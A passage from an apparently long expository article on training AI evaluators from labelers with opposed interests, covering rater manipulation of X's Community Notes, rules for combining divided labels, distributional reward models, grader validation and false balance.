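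When about 20% of raters did this to helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published none of that side's helpful notes, while the other side's notes were unaffected. The share of raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side. When about 12% of raters marked down helpful notes from both sides, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

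X filters out raters whose ratings too often conflict with the final outcome. In the simulation, this worked well while dishonest raters were rare, but once they exceeded about 12% of raters, they changed the outcomes themselves and the filter stopped catching them. Even when all raters were honest and unpolarized, the algorithm left roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished.

Nobody knows what share of X's real raters behave this way, although Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated low ratings. On a panel recruited for its opposed interests, nearly everyone would have a motive to do the same. They might not all act on it, but a safeguard that fails when 12% of raters do isn't reassuring.

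Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, used real ratings to study the opposite problem, getting poor notes published. They estimate that a coordinated group could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores past the threshold by adding fewer than ten ratings. The share is up to 31.6% for all notes below the threshold, many of which were already close to it. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be pushed past the threshold with so few ratings. The estimated cost for a single note is about $30, mostly for maintaining the accounts.

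The analysis also shows that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. A scoring rule that allows this can't be strategyproof, because someone who dislikes a note may help it by rating it honestly.

These figures come from offline runs of the core formula alone, without X's other safeguards or the ratings that real users would add once they saw a bad note. However, the researchers used a simplified calculation that may overstate how many ratings a group would need.

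### Defenses

X recalculates scores without raters whose behavior looks coordinated, and also without the most active 0.1%. After their study, Selvam and colleagues added another check, called population sample filtering. X recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it asked contributors to give, and doesn't show the note if this score differs too much from the original. People who want to influence a particular note can't choose to be asked about it, so if X asks one contributor in a hundred, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts. This raises the estimated cost from $30 to about $3,000. The higher figure is a calculation, and the researchers don't report how much manipulation the check has prevented.

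An AI developer that hires its panel gets this protection with little effort, because it decides who labels what. It can also check that each labeler is a real person, which makes fake accounts much less of a threat. Checking which side a labeler is on is harder. If the developer reserves half its places for conservatives, a liberal who wants the work, or more influence over the standard, has a reason to claim to be conservative.

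Another approach is to give careful raters more influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once X's model has allowed for generosity and ideology, it treats all raters as equally informative about a note's quality. They change one term in the formula:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + rater weight × note quality + rater factor × note factor

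A rater gets a high weight if her ratings follow the quality that the model estimates from everyone's ratings, after allowing for ideology. Someone who always clicks "helpful", or who supports whatever her own side writes, gets a low weight. The researchers first considered trusting raters whose behavior is easy to predict, a standard approach in statistics, but extreme partisans are very predictable, so this gave them the most weight.

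The researchers tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. Most weights stayed close to 1, though the 1% of raters with the lowest weights had less than half the normal influence. For notes with many ratings, the new formula needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. The accuracy measure compares each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so by itself it would not detect a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer. But the new formula also did better on synthetic data, where the researchers knew each note's true quality.

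The researchers then simulated groups of raters from one side giving the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than under X's formula, depending on the size of the attack. The test was fairly demanding because the simulated attackers had real rating histories and so started with established weights. But most of the attack's effect on scores remained, and the researchers say the method isn't guaranteed to be strategyproof. Weighting raters by reputation also gives people something new to manipulate.

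A further drawback of the method for a contested standard is that it gives less influence to people who disagree with everyone else for reasons other than left–right ideology. A labeler from a small community who notices an insult that others miss could look just like a careless labeler.

### Whether opposing exaggerations cancel out

Landlords will exaggerate in one direction and tenants in the other, but how well recruiting both sides corrects for this depends on how much they exaggerate. Suppose a panel with equal numbers of each scores two answers about rent control. The table shows the average scores when everyone is honest, when everyone moves their scores halfway to their preferred end of the scale, and when everyone moves them all the way.

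| Labelers' behavior | First answer: tenants, landlords | First answer: mean | Second answer: tenants, landlords | Second answer: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Halfway to the extreme | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75, 0.05 | 0.40 |
| All the way | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 |

Moderate exaggeration does little harm here because the first answer still scores higher, and a reward model mainly needs the correct ranking of two answers. With complete exaggeration, the two sides cancel out exactly, but the scores no longer contain any information about the answers. If the developer hired 60 tenants and 40 landlords, both answers would score 0.60, which reflects only the makeup of the panel.

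The sides may not exaggerate equally either. An owner of 500 apartments has far more to gain from a favorable standard than any single tenant, and a trade association could coordinate its members. If landlords exaggerate as much as the scale allows and tenants stay honest, the first answer's mean falls from 0.60 to 0.35. But the landlords then give both answers the same score, so they lose their influence over which one ranks higher.

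Exaggerations also can't cancel out if they are about different items. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, dishonest raters marked down helpful notes from one side. If the other side retaliated, it would mark down different notes, and readers would probably lose good notes from both sides.

Taking the median of the whole panel stops exaggeration, but it can also let one neutral labeler set the score. Suppose ten landlords all score an answer at 0.4 or below, ten tenants all score it at 0.6 or above, and one neutral labeler scores it at 0.5. The median is 0.5, and it stays there however much either side exaggerates. The developer has paid for twenty opposed labelers, but their only effect is to keep the neutral labeler's score within the range between the two sides. Some arbitration panels work similarly, with each party choosing one member and a neutral chair often casting the deciding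 vote.

Many people with a stake may not bother to lie, since one label among thousands changes little. Their honesty probably also depends on what the developer tells them. Fleisig and colleagues want labelers to know what their labels are for, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats labelers as strategic once they understand the rule for combining labels. Keeping that rule secret would make it harder for either side to trust the result.

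A developer could measure strategic labeling directly by randomly dividing landlords and tenants into two mixed groups. It would truthfully tell one group that their labels will train an evaluator that companies will use, and the other that only researchers will see their labels. If landlords and tenants disagree more in the first group, the extra disagreement is an estimate of the effect. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

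## How should divided labels be combined?

Even if landlords and tenants label honestly, the developer has to combine two sets of labels into one target. Different rules for combining them can select different replies from the same labels, and each rule depends on an assumption about fairness that developers rarely state.

### Four replies and five rules

Suppose 60 labelers from side A and 40 from side B use a scale from 0 to 1 to score four replies to a question about rent control. Reply W leans toward side A, X argues side A's case outright, Y sets out both sides' cases, and Z is a refusal to answer.

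| Reply | Side A | Side B | Pooled mean | Mean, equal weight per side | Lower score | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| X | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

X has the highest pooled mean, although side B strongly dislikes it. When each side gets equal weight, W has the highest mean. Y is chosen under maximin, which maximizes the lower of the two sides' scores, and also has the highest product of the two scores. Maximum equal approval also favors Y, because both sides prefer it to Z, even though the gap between their scores is smaller for Z.

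The pooled mean treats every labeler alike and lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Replacing W with X raises approval by 0.15 for each of 60 people and lowers it by 0.20 for each of the other 40, so total approval rises slightly. But the developer chose the 60–40 split. With 57 labelers from side A and 43 from side B, W would have the highest mean, and with 47 and 53, Y would. The pooled mean is therefore reasonable only if the panel's proportions have some justification, such as matching the public's.

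Giving each side equal total weight fixes this by counting each member of side B one and a half times as much as each member of side A. A large gain for one side can still outweigh a smaller loss for the other. Maximin rules out that trade whenever it hurts the less satisfied side. This can be extreme too, because maximin would choose a reply that scores 0.59 with both sides over one that scores 0.99 with one side and 0.58 with the other.

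Multiplying the two sides' average scores gives a compromise based on proportional changes. Moving from W to Y multiplies side A's score by 0.75 and side B's by 1.45, so the product rises. Economists call this rule Nash welfare, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as favoring broad approval over results that please one group at another's expense. But if the developer multiplies all 100 individual scores instead of the two averages, and everyone on a side gives the same score, W narrowly beats Y because 60 of the scores come from side A.

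Most of these rules also assume that a score means the same thing on both sides. Suppose side A's labelers are generous, so that their 0.80 expresses no more approval than a 0.40 from side B, and the developer corrects for this by halving side A's scores. Maximin and maximum equal approval now pick W instead of Y, while the two means switch to Y. Only the product still picks the same reply, because multiplying one side's scores by a constant can't change which product is largest. Stray's original definition counts the share of people who approve, which helps a little, but some people say they approve more readily than others. Having both sides score a few uncontroversial replies would at least show whether one side is generally more generous.

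The choice is much simpler for a moderator who can only keep a comment or remove it. If a is the share of side A that wants removal and b is the share of side B that does, then maximin, the product and the equally weighted mean all remove the comment exactly when a + b is more than 1. Maximum equal approval doesn't settle the choice, because the gap between the sides is the same either way. The moderator still has to choose whether to give each person or each side equal weight. If 75% of side A and 20% of side B want a comment removed, that is 53 of the 100 labelers (45 from side A and 8 from side B), so a majority vote removes it. Giving each side equal weight keeps the comment, because a + b is only 0.95.

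### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, without choosing among these rules. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes this method when the data contain hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the model. In most datasets, that includes which side a labeler is on. The paper shows that if labelers compare every pair of replies equally often and the model can give each reply any score, the model ranks replies by Borda count, which is the share of a reply's comparisons that it wins.

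A reply's score therefore depends on the other replies in the dataset. Suppose everyone in the rent control example ranks the replies by their side's scores, and side B's labelers, who like W and Z equally, split evenly between those two. The table shows how many of the labelers' comparisons each reply wins.

| Candidates | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X and Y | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| The same plus one refusal | 180 | 180 | 180 |
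| The same plus two similar refusals | 260 | 240 | 280 |

The reward model scores X highest when the replies being compared include no refusal. Adding one refusal makes the other three replies tie, and adding a second makes Y score highest. The labelers' preferences stay the same, and none of them ranks a refusal first. Adding refusals helps Y against X because every labeler prefers Y to a refusal, whereas side B prefers a refusal to X.

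Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that clones are especially common in this setting because a language model that writes the candidate replies will often paraphrase the same answer. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbors, which requires the developer to define how close two replies are. A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training gets a different rule, called Copeland, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. X wins all of its contests 60 to 40, with or without refusals, so side B's labels have no effect.

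The Borda count also tends to underweight strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and slightly prefer replies that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps the majority a little and badly hurts the students who needed to know. A rule that added up benefits would keep the grants in its replies. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever feels most strongly could let extremists set the standard.

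Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average of people's satisfaction give the same ranking when disagreement has the same random pattern for every reply. Disagreement over length or format may roughly meet this condition, but disagreement over X and Y doesn't, because only X divides the two sides.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Both sides prefer Y to the refusal Z, and every rule above except a bare comparison of gaps also ranks Y higher. A trained reward model can still score Z higher, as Ge and others proved in 2024 for models that add up weighted features of a reply. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to more flexible models, including neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more.

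This happens because one set of weights has to fit every comparison. Suppose a labeler cares mainly about accuracy but also slightly prefers longer replies. Most of the pairs she compares differ greatly in length, but in one pair the more accurate reply is slightly shorter, and she picks it. If training limits the size of the weights, it may put almost all the weight on length, which ranks most pairs correctly but gets that one wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between labelers can have the same effect as a limit on the weights, because training penalizes large scores on pairs that people dispute.

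They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, simple models respect unanimous preferences if the differences between compared items are equally large and spread evenly across all directions. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting pairs. The proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often large reward models violate unanimous preferences. Developers can check this fairly easily by collecting pairs on which both sides agree and testing whether the model ranks them the same way.

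### What no rule can do

Two modest requirements for a voting rule seem reasonable. If everyone prefers one reply to another, the rule should rank it higher, and the ranking of two replies should depend only on how people rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, the only rule that meets both requirements and turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking is a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training on human feedback. The Borda count avoids dictatorship by violating the second requirement, which is why adding refusals changed the winner.

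Voting separately on each pair meets both requirements, but it may not produce a ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the replies P, Q and R from best to worst. Tenants rank them P, Q, R, small landlords rank them Q, R, P, and construction firms rank them R, P, Q. Two-thirds of people then prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. No reward model can reproduce this, because P's score would have to be higher than Q's, Q's higher than R's, and R's higher than P's. This can't happen with only two groups, each united in its ranking, because the larger group wins every vote.

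One solution is to choose the reply by lottery. A maximal lottery gives each reply a probability such that no other reply or lottery would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. For P, Q and R, it picks each a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this rule has the best possible worst case when each labeler supplies one anonymous comparison. They measure loss as the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the rule achieves. When labelers choose very decisively, the worst-case ratio for ordinary reward training is at least about twice as high. But the lottery protects minorities only when majorities conflict with each other, so in the rent control example it picks X every time.

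Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. Averaging scores meets both requirements without a dictator because it takes into account how strongly people feel, but it assumes that scores are comparable between people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a large literature on what becomes possible when the requirements are weaker. For a developer, the theorem is mainly a reason to stop looking for a perfect rule and ask which defect would do the least harm.

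*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also discusses a theorem by Amartya Sen that is relevant to letting users decide for themselves. Suppose a chatbot could show a satire of religion to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann is devout and would prefer that nobody read it, but she would rather read it herself than have Ben enjoy it. Ben would like to read it, but he would rather Ann had to. If each controls their own screen, Ben reads it and Ann doesn't. Yet both would prefer that Ann read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both personal choices and unanimous preferences. Most people would probably side with personal choice here, which suggests that even unanimity isn't always worth protecting.

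### Voting on food donations

An early attempt to apply a voting rule to people with a real stake in the outcome dealt with distributing surplus food. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, matches donations from shops and caterers with organizations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver the food. Its staff made the matches by hand, often choosing what was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so poorer neighborhoods may get less.

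Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working with 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to design an algorithm that matches donations to recipients. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance, poverty rate and time since they last received a donation. A model learned each participant's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they then chose the model or the rule, whichever represented them better.

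For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, a model gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. If one model ranks them a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with three points, a gets two and c gets one. The system shows staff the leading options with each group's average ranking, and a person makes the final decision.

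On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without hurting efficiency. Participants trusted it and thought it was fair. The models of individual participants also seem to have been good. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and that their models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

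Participants could also inspect and approve the model that voted for them, whereas nobody in jury learning approves their simulated juror. But only 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions, and the people who eat the food did not take part. The groups also need each other, because the service fails if volunteers quit or donors stop calling. Landlords and tenants who disagree about how a chatbot should describe rent control have less reason to compromise. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems that combine models from many contributors, but does not implement the vote.

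### Rewards that keep the division

A developer can train a reward model to predict how much people's scores for a reply will vary, instead of combining the labels before training. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each reply. Another predicts the probability of each of several possible scores, so it can represent a reply that many people love and many hate.

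The developer can then train the chatbot on a low point in the distribution instead of the mean. In the rent control example, if everyone on a side gives the same score, the bottom 1% of scores for each reply come from whichever side likes it less. Maximizing those scores picks Y, as maximin does, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which side. But two hostile or careless labelers in a hundred could ruin any reply's score.

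Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on data in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. That fell to 13.4% with a model that predicts several possible scores for each reply, when replies were compared by the bottom 1% of those scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These labelers disagreed because they had different instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method works for political opponents.

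Comparisons alone also can't determine the scale of the variance, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in a model leaves its predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual replies, one for whether the reply is better than a low threshold and one for whether it is better than a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a reply above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is also about 0.5. If the figures for a second reply are 60% and 40%, its mean is still 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 2. An ordinary average would treat the two replies as equal, although people disagree far more about the second.

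The method improved reward models and the chatbots trained on them across four datasets. But Fang and colleagues took the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges. A developer who wants to know how far landlords and tenants differ would need to ask both groups.

### One reward model per side

If the developer knows the sides, it can train a separate reward model for each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and others proposed in 2024, among the methods that make the aggregation rule explicit. It trains the chatbot to maximize the average reward of the least satisfied group:

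choose the chatbot that maximizes the minimum over groups of (that group's average reward)

This method averages each side's scores across all prompts before taking the lower one, which isn't the same as applying maximin to each reply. Suppose a chatbot's answer on guns scores 0.9 with conservatives and 0.3 with liberals, and its answer on abortion scores 0.3 and 0.9. Its average is 0.6 with each side, so it would beat a chatbot that scores 0.55 with both sides on both subjects, even though it gives each side an answer that side dislikes. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable to both sides has to take the lower score for each reply before averaging.

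Separate models also require more informative data, because indifference and real division look the same in single anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of labeler. Collecting a second comparison from each person costs little compared with recruiting a second side.

A developer can also keep several reward models and postpone the choice until someone uses the chatbot. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) aims to match the spread of human values in the population. In the rent control example, one simple version would give each side's favorite reply in proportion to that side's size, so X 60% of the time and Y 40%. Average approval would be 0.81 on side A and 0.35 on side B, about the same as always giving W. A chatbot could instead present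 several reasonable answers at once, which is close to what Y already does.

Steerable models adapt to each user. If side A's members got reply X and side B's got reply Y, approval would be 0.95 on side A and 0.58 on side B, which no single reply can match. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) show that building a steerable model doesn't require knowing who gave which label. Their system finds the main directions in which people's choices vary, then asks a new user a few questions to estimate how much that person cares about each. They tested it on simulated tasks such as driving and controlling a robot arm, not on chatbots. Steering has the same echo-chamber risk as giving each side its own chatbot, and it can't be used to decide whether a public comment stays up.

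### What a single number loses

Reinforcement learning still needs one number per reply, and it can turn a modest majority into near-total dominance. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of training is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is the strength of training. A 60–40 split gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply and β is 1, it will choose between them 60–40 after training. If β is 10, it will give the majority's favorite about 98% of the time.

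Bradley–Terry scores can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between two replies' scores, and that gap doesn't always track disagreement well. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three people estimated how a group of ten would split over each of 150 pairs of replies. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then used an AI model's simulated votes to require larger gaps on pairs where people would probably agree. This raised the correlation for prompts with several correct answers to 0.63, which left most of the shortfall.

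Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that the basic mistake is to look for a single winning answer. In their example, people date Malaysia's independence to either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya and other territories formed Malaysia. A target that keeps only one date discards an answer that many Malaysians would accept. Chua and colleagues call this preference-validity compression.

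Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts on locally disputed subjects. Three of them saw each prompt with three replies and marked each reply acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to at least two people. The reply in the third position came first on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that those answers reflect different cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. The study also didn't train a reward model. An ordinary one might well give two acceptable replies similar scores, in which case most of the loss would come from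 the chatbot's later training. A simple improvement would be to ask labelers which replies are acceptable as well as which is best, since a developer who asks only for a favorite can't tell which other replies were acceptable.

### Does the rule matter more than the panel?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both the labelers and the rule for combining their labels. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged replies to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven small language models on different parts of the data, without a separate reward model, and had GPT-4o mini score the results.

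Training on women's ratings made the models' toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049 compared with conservatives' ratings. The way of combining the ratings made a larger difference:

| How the developer combines the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average | 0.229 |
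| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which removes the disagreement, did about as well as keeping every rating. The advantage over majority voting may come from keeping degrees of toxicity rather than individual views. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to yes or no but kept every rating, the improvement fell from 0.242 to 0.198. The model trained only on items with full agreement may have done poorly simply because raters disagreed about 85% of the items, which left it little training data.

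The scoring is also a problem for applying the study to a contested standard. It treats lower toxicity as better, using GPT-4o mini to classify text as toxic, but the raters disagreed about what counts as toxic. The study is good evidence that the combining rule can change a model's behavior more than the panel's makeup does, but it can't show which rule represents the panel best.

### Testing a grader when people disagree

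Developers usually test an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Each person picks one answer per item, and the developer chooses the grader that most often matches the majority. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when a rater considers more than one answer reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Thirty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 40 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 think both are. If everyone has to choose one label, between 30 and 60 people will choose "toxic", depending on how the last 30 choose. A grader may agree with these people about which labels are reasonable but choose a different one, and the test will count that as an error. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can reveal how many people found both labels reasonable, unless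 the instructions say what to do in that case.

One proposal is to ask raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For example, 60 people might mark a comment "toxic" and 70 "not toxic", with some marking both. The developer compares those shares with the grader's, and whoever uses the grader decides how to handle doubtful comments. A children's website might remove anything that half of people could reasonably call toxic, while a political forum might be more lenient.

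Guerdan and colleagues compared eight language models as graders on 11 rating tasks. They had only forced choices from people, so they simulated the fuller answers under a range of assumptions about how often someone who gave one answer would have accepted the other. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when measured against the forced choices. Measured against the simulated fuller answers, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions to allow or remove text were 30% less consistent with people's. The models are old, so the ranking no longer matters, but the experiment shows that forced choices can badly misrank graders. It doesn't show how often they do so in practice.

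Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" or "tie" option with clear instructions, or letting raters mark several answers. A developer who already has forced choices can collect both forced-choice and multiple-answer ratings for a small sample, and 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. If collecting more ratings is impossible, the developer should compare the grader's distribution of answers with the human raters' distribution instead of counting matches with the majority.

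When labelers have opposed interests, the developer should also report results separately for each side. Suppose one evaluator matches side A's labels 90% of the time and side B's 50%, while another matches each side's labels 72% of the time. On the 60–40 panel, the first evaluator has the higher pooled accuracy, at 74%. Pooling the test results therefore brings back the problem of pooling the labels, and a developer who trained an evaluator with maximin could lose the benefit by choosing the final version on pooled accuracy.

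## Does approval from both sides make a standard correct or fair?

An evaluator trained to reward only the answers that both landlords and tenants accept could still reward false statements, even if both groups label honestly. It could also be unfair to people in neither group, such as someone looking for a first apartment.

Approval from opponents is some evidence that a claim is true, because one of them usually has a reason to reject it. For example, tenants might accept factual claims that help their case 96% of the time when the claims are true and 80% when they are false, while landlords might accept the same claims 60% of the time when true and 10% when false. A tenant's approval then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.2, and a landlord's multiplies them by 6. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, approval from two tenants raises that to 59%, while approval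 from one tenant and one landlord raises it to 88%. This calculation assumes that the labelers' mistakes are independent. If both got the claim from the same inaccurate news story, the landlord's approval adds much less evidence.

Opponents also have a motive to look for each other's errors. Martel (2024) cites evidence that people in community fact-checking systems are more likely to flag posts from the other side and to rate their own side's fact-checks highly. Martel, Allen and colleagues argue in *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* (2025) that wanting to help one's side and wanting to be accurate operate separately. More politically motivated people may therefore often be more accurate.

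### Balanced crowds and fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary Americans' ratings of 207 news articles with those of professional fact-checkers. Facebook's software had flagged the articles for checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 laypeople each read only the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles, and the researchers averaged the ratings within small, politically balanced groups.

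The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. The average rating of eight laypeople who could see an article's publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66. A group of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

This comparison somewhat overstates the crowd's performance, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them and so easier to match. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the others would correlate with their average at about 0.72, which is higher than the crowd's result. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes another test in which the best crowds scored 68%, just below a single professional's 69.4%.

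The crowds did worst on articles the fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one true article and one that isn't, 26 laypeople would rate the true one higher about 91% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, but only about 76% of the time when they weren't. All the fact-checkers chose the same category for just under half of the articles, and they agreed less about political articles than about others.

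Allen and colleagues measured a crowd's accuracy by its agreement with fact-checkers, and political balance made little difference. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but an all-Democratic crowd was not significantly better than a balanced one. A developer can therefore include both parties without losing much accuracy, but the study doesn't show that including both improves it. One side also disputes this measure of accuracy. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased.

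These raters worked alone, so they could not correct each other. *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians* reports two experiments, with 180 and 240 people, in which participants judged 20 political statements, saw other people's judgments and then revised their own. They became more accurate than a control group only when the judgments they saw came from a politically mixed group.

### Articles that opponents write together

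Wikipedia's editors have to settle on a single text. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied about 233,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They placed editors on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) based on how much text each had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. They measured an article's polarization as the variance of its editors' positions and used a program to grade its quality on six levels.

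Articles with more polarized editors tended to be better. One unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the other subjects. A whole unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same politics and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the regression uses the variance directly, a difference of 0.04 raises a political article's odds of a higher grade by about 12%.

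Polarized teams had longer and less abusive debates and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as its neutrality policy and its ban on original research. Editors who challenged a like-minded group alone had more bitter conflicts, often ending in bans. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political division among the Serbian editors as a strength.

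But these editors chose what to work on and with whom, so those willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. The grading program also measures features of the text and doesn't check whether claims are true. The study supports having opponents argue under enforceable rules more than polling them separately, because Wikipedia editors have to answer objections and cite sources, while labelers only have to give a score.

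### False balance

Emily Maitlis, a former BBC presenter, complained that it might take producers five minutes to find 60 economists who feared Brexit and five hours to find one who supported it, yet the program would present one of each. The Conversation's *How maths can help the BBC with impartial reporting* quotes her to show how equal treatment can mislead. Viewers on both sides might approve of such a program and wrongly conclude that economists were evenly divided.

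Requiring equal approval from both sides can favor a misleading answer. Suppose an answer that states a well-supported finding about vaccine safety gets an approval score of 0.90 from one side and 0.30 from the other, while an answer that calls the question open gets 0.60 from both. A rule that picks the answer with the highest equal approval would select the second answer, which is misleading because the finding is well supported.

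The two sides can also share a mistake. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated how many of the world's children are vaccinated. Liberals and conservatives might both trust an answer that gives the wrong figure over one that gives the right one, and no rule for combining their labels would fix that.

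In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the paper on the PARETO study, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply. They suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. Stray had earlier discussed how a chatbot should answer a question about the shape of the earth. Hedging would be tiresome for most users, but for a user who believes the earth is flat, he would include the best flat-earth arguments, hoping that the arguments for a round earth would be more convincing. That seems reasonable for one user's conversation, but it is much less reassuring for an evaluator model, which would apply the same standard to millions of answers about vaccines.

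### Reward models trained on facts

A developer might try to avoid the dispute by training an evaluator only on uncontroversial facts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained small language models of three sizes as reward models on four datasets of scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and very obvious truths. Each model learned to score true statements above false ones. The researchers then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

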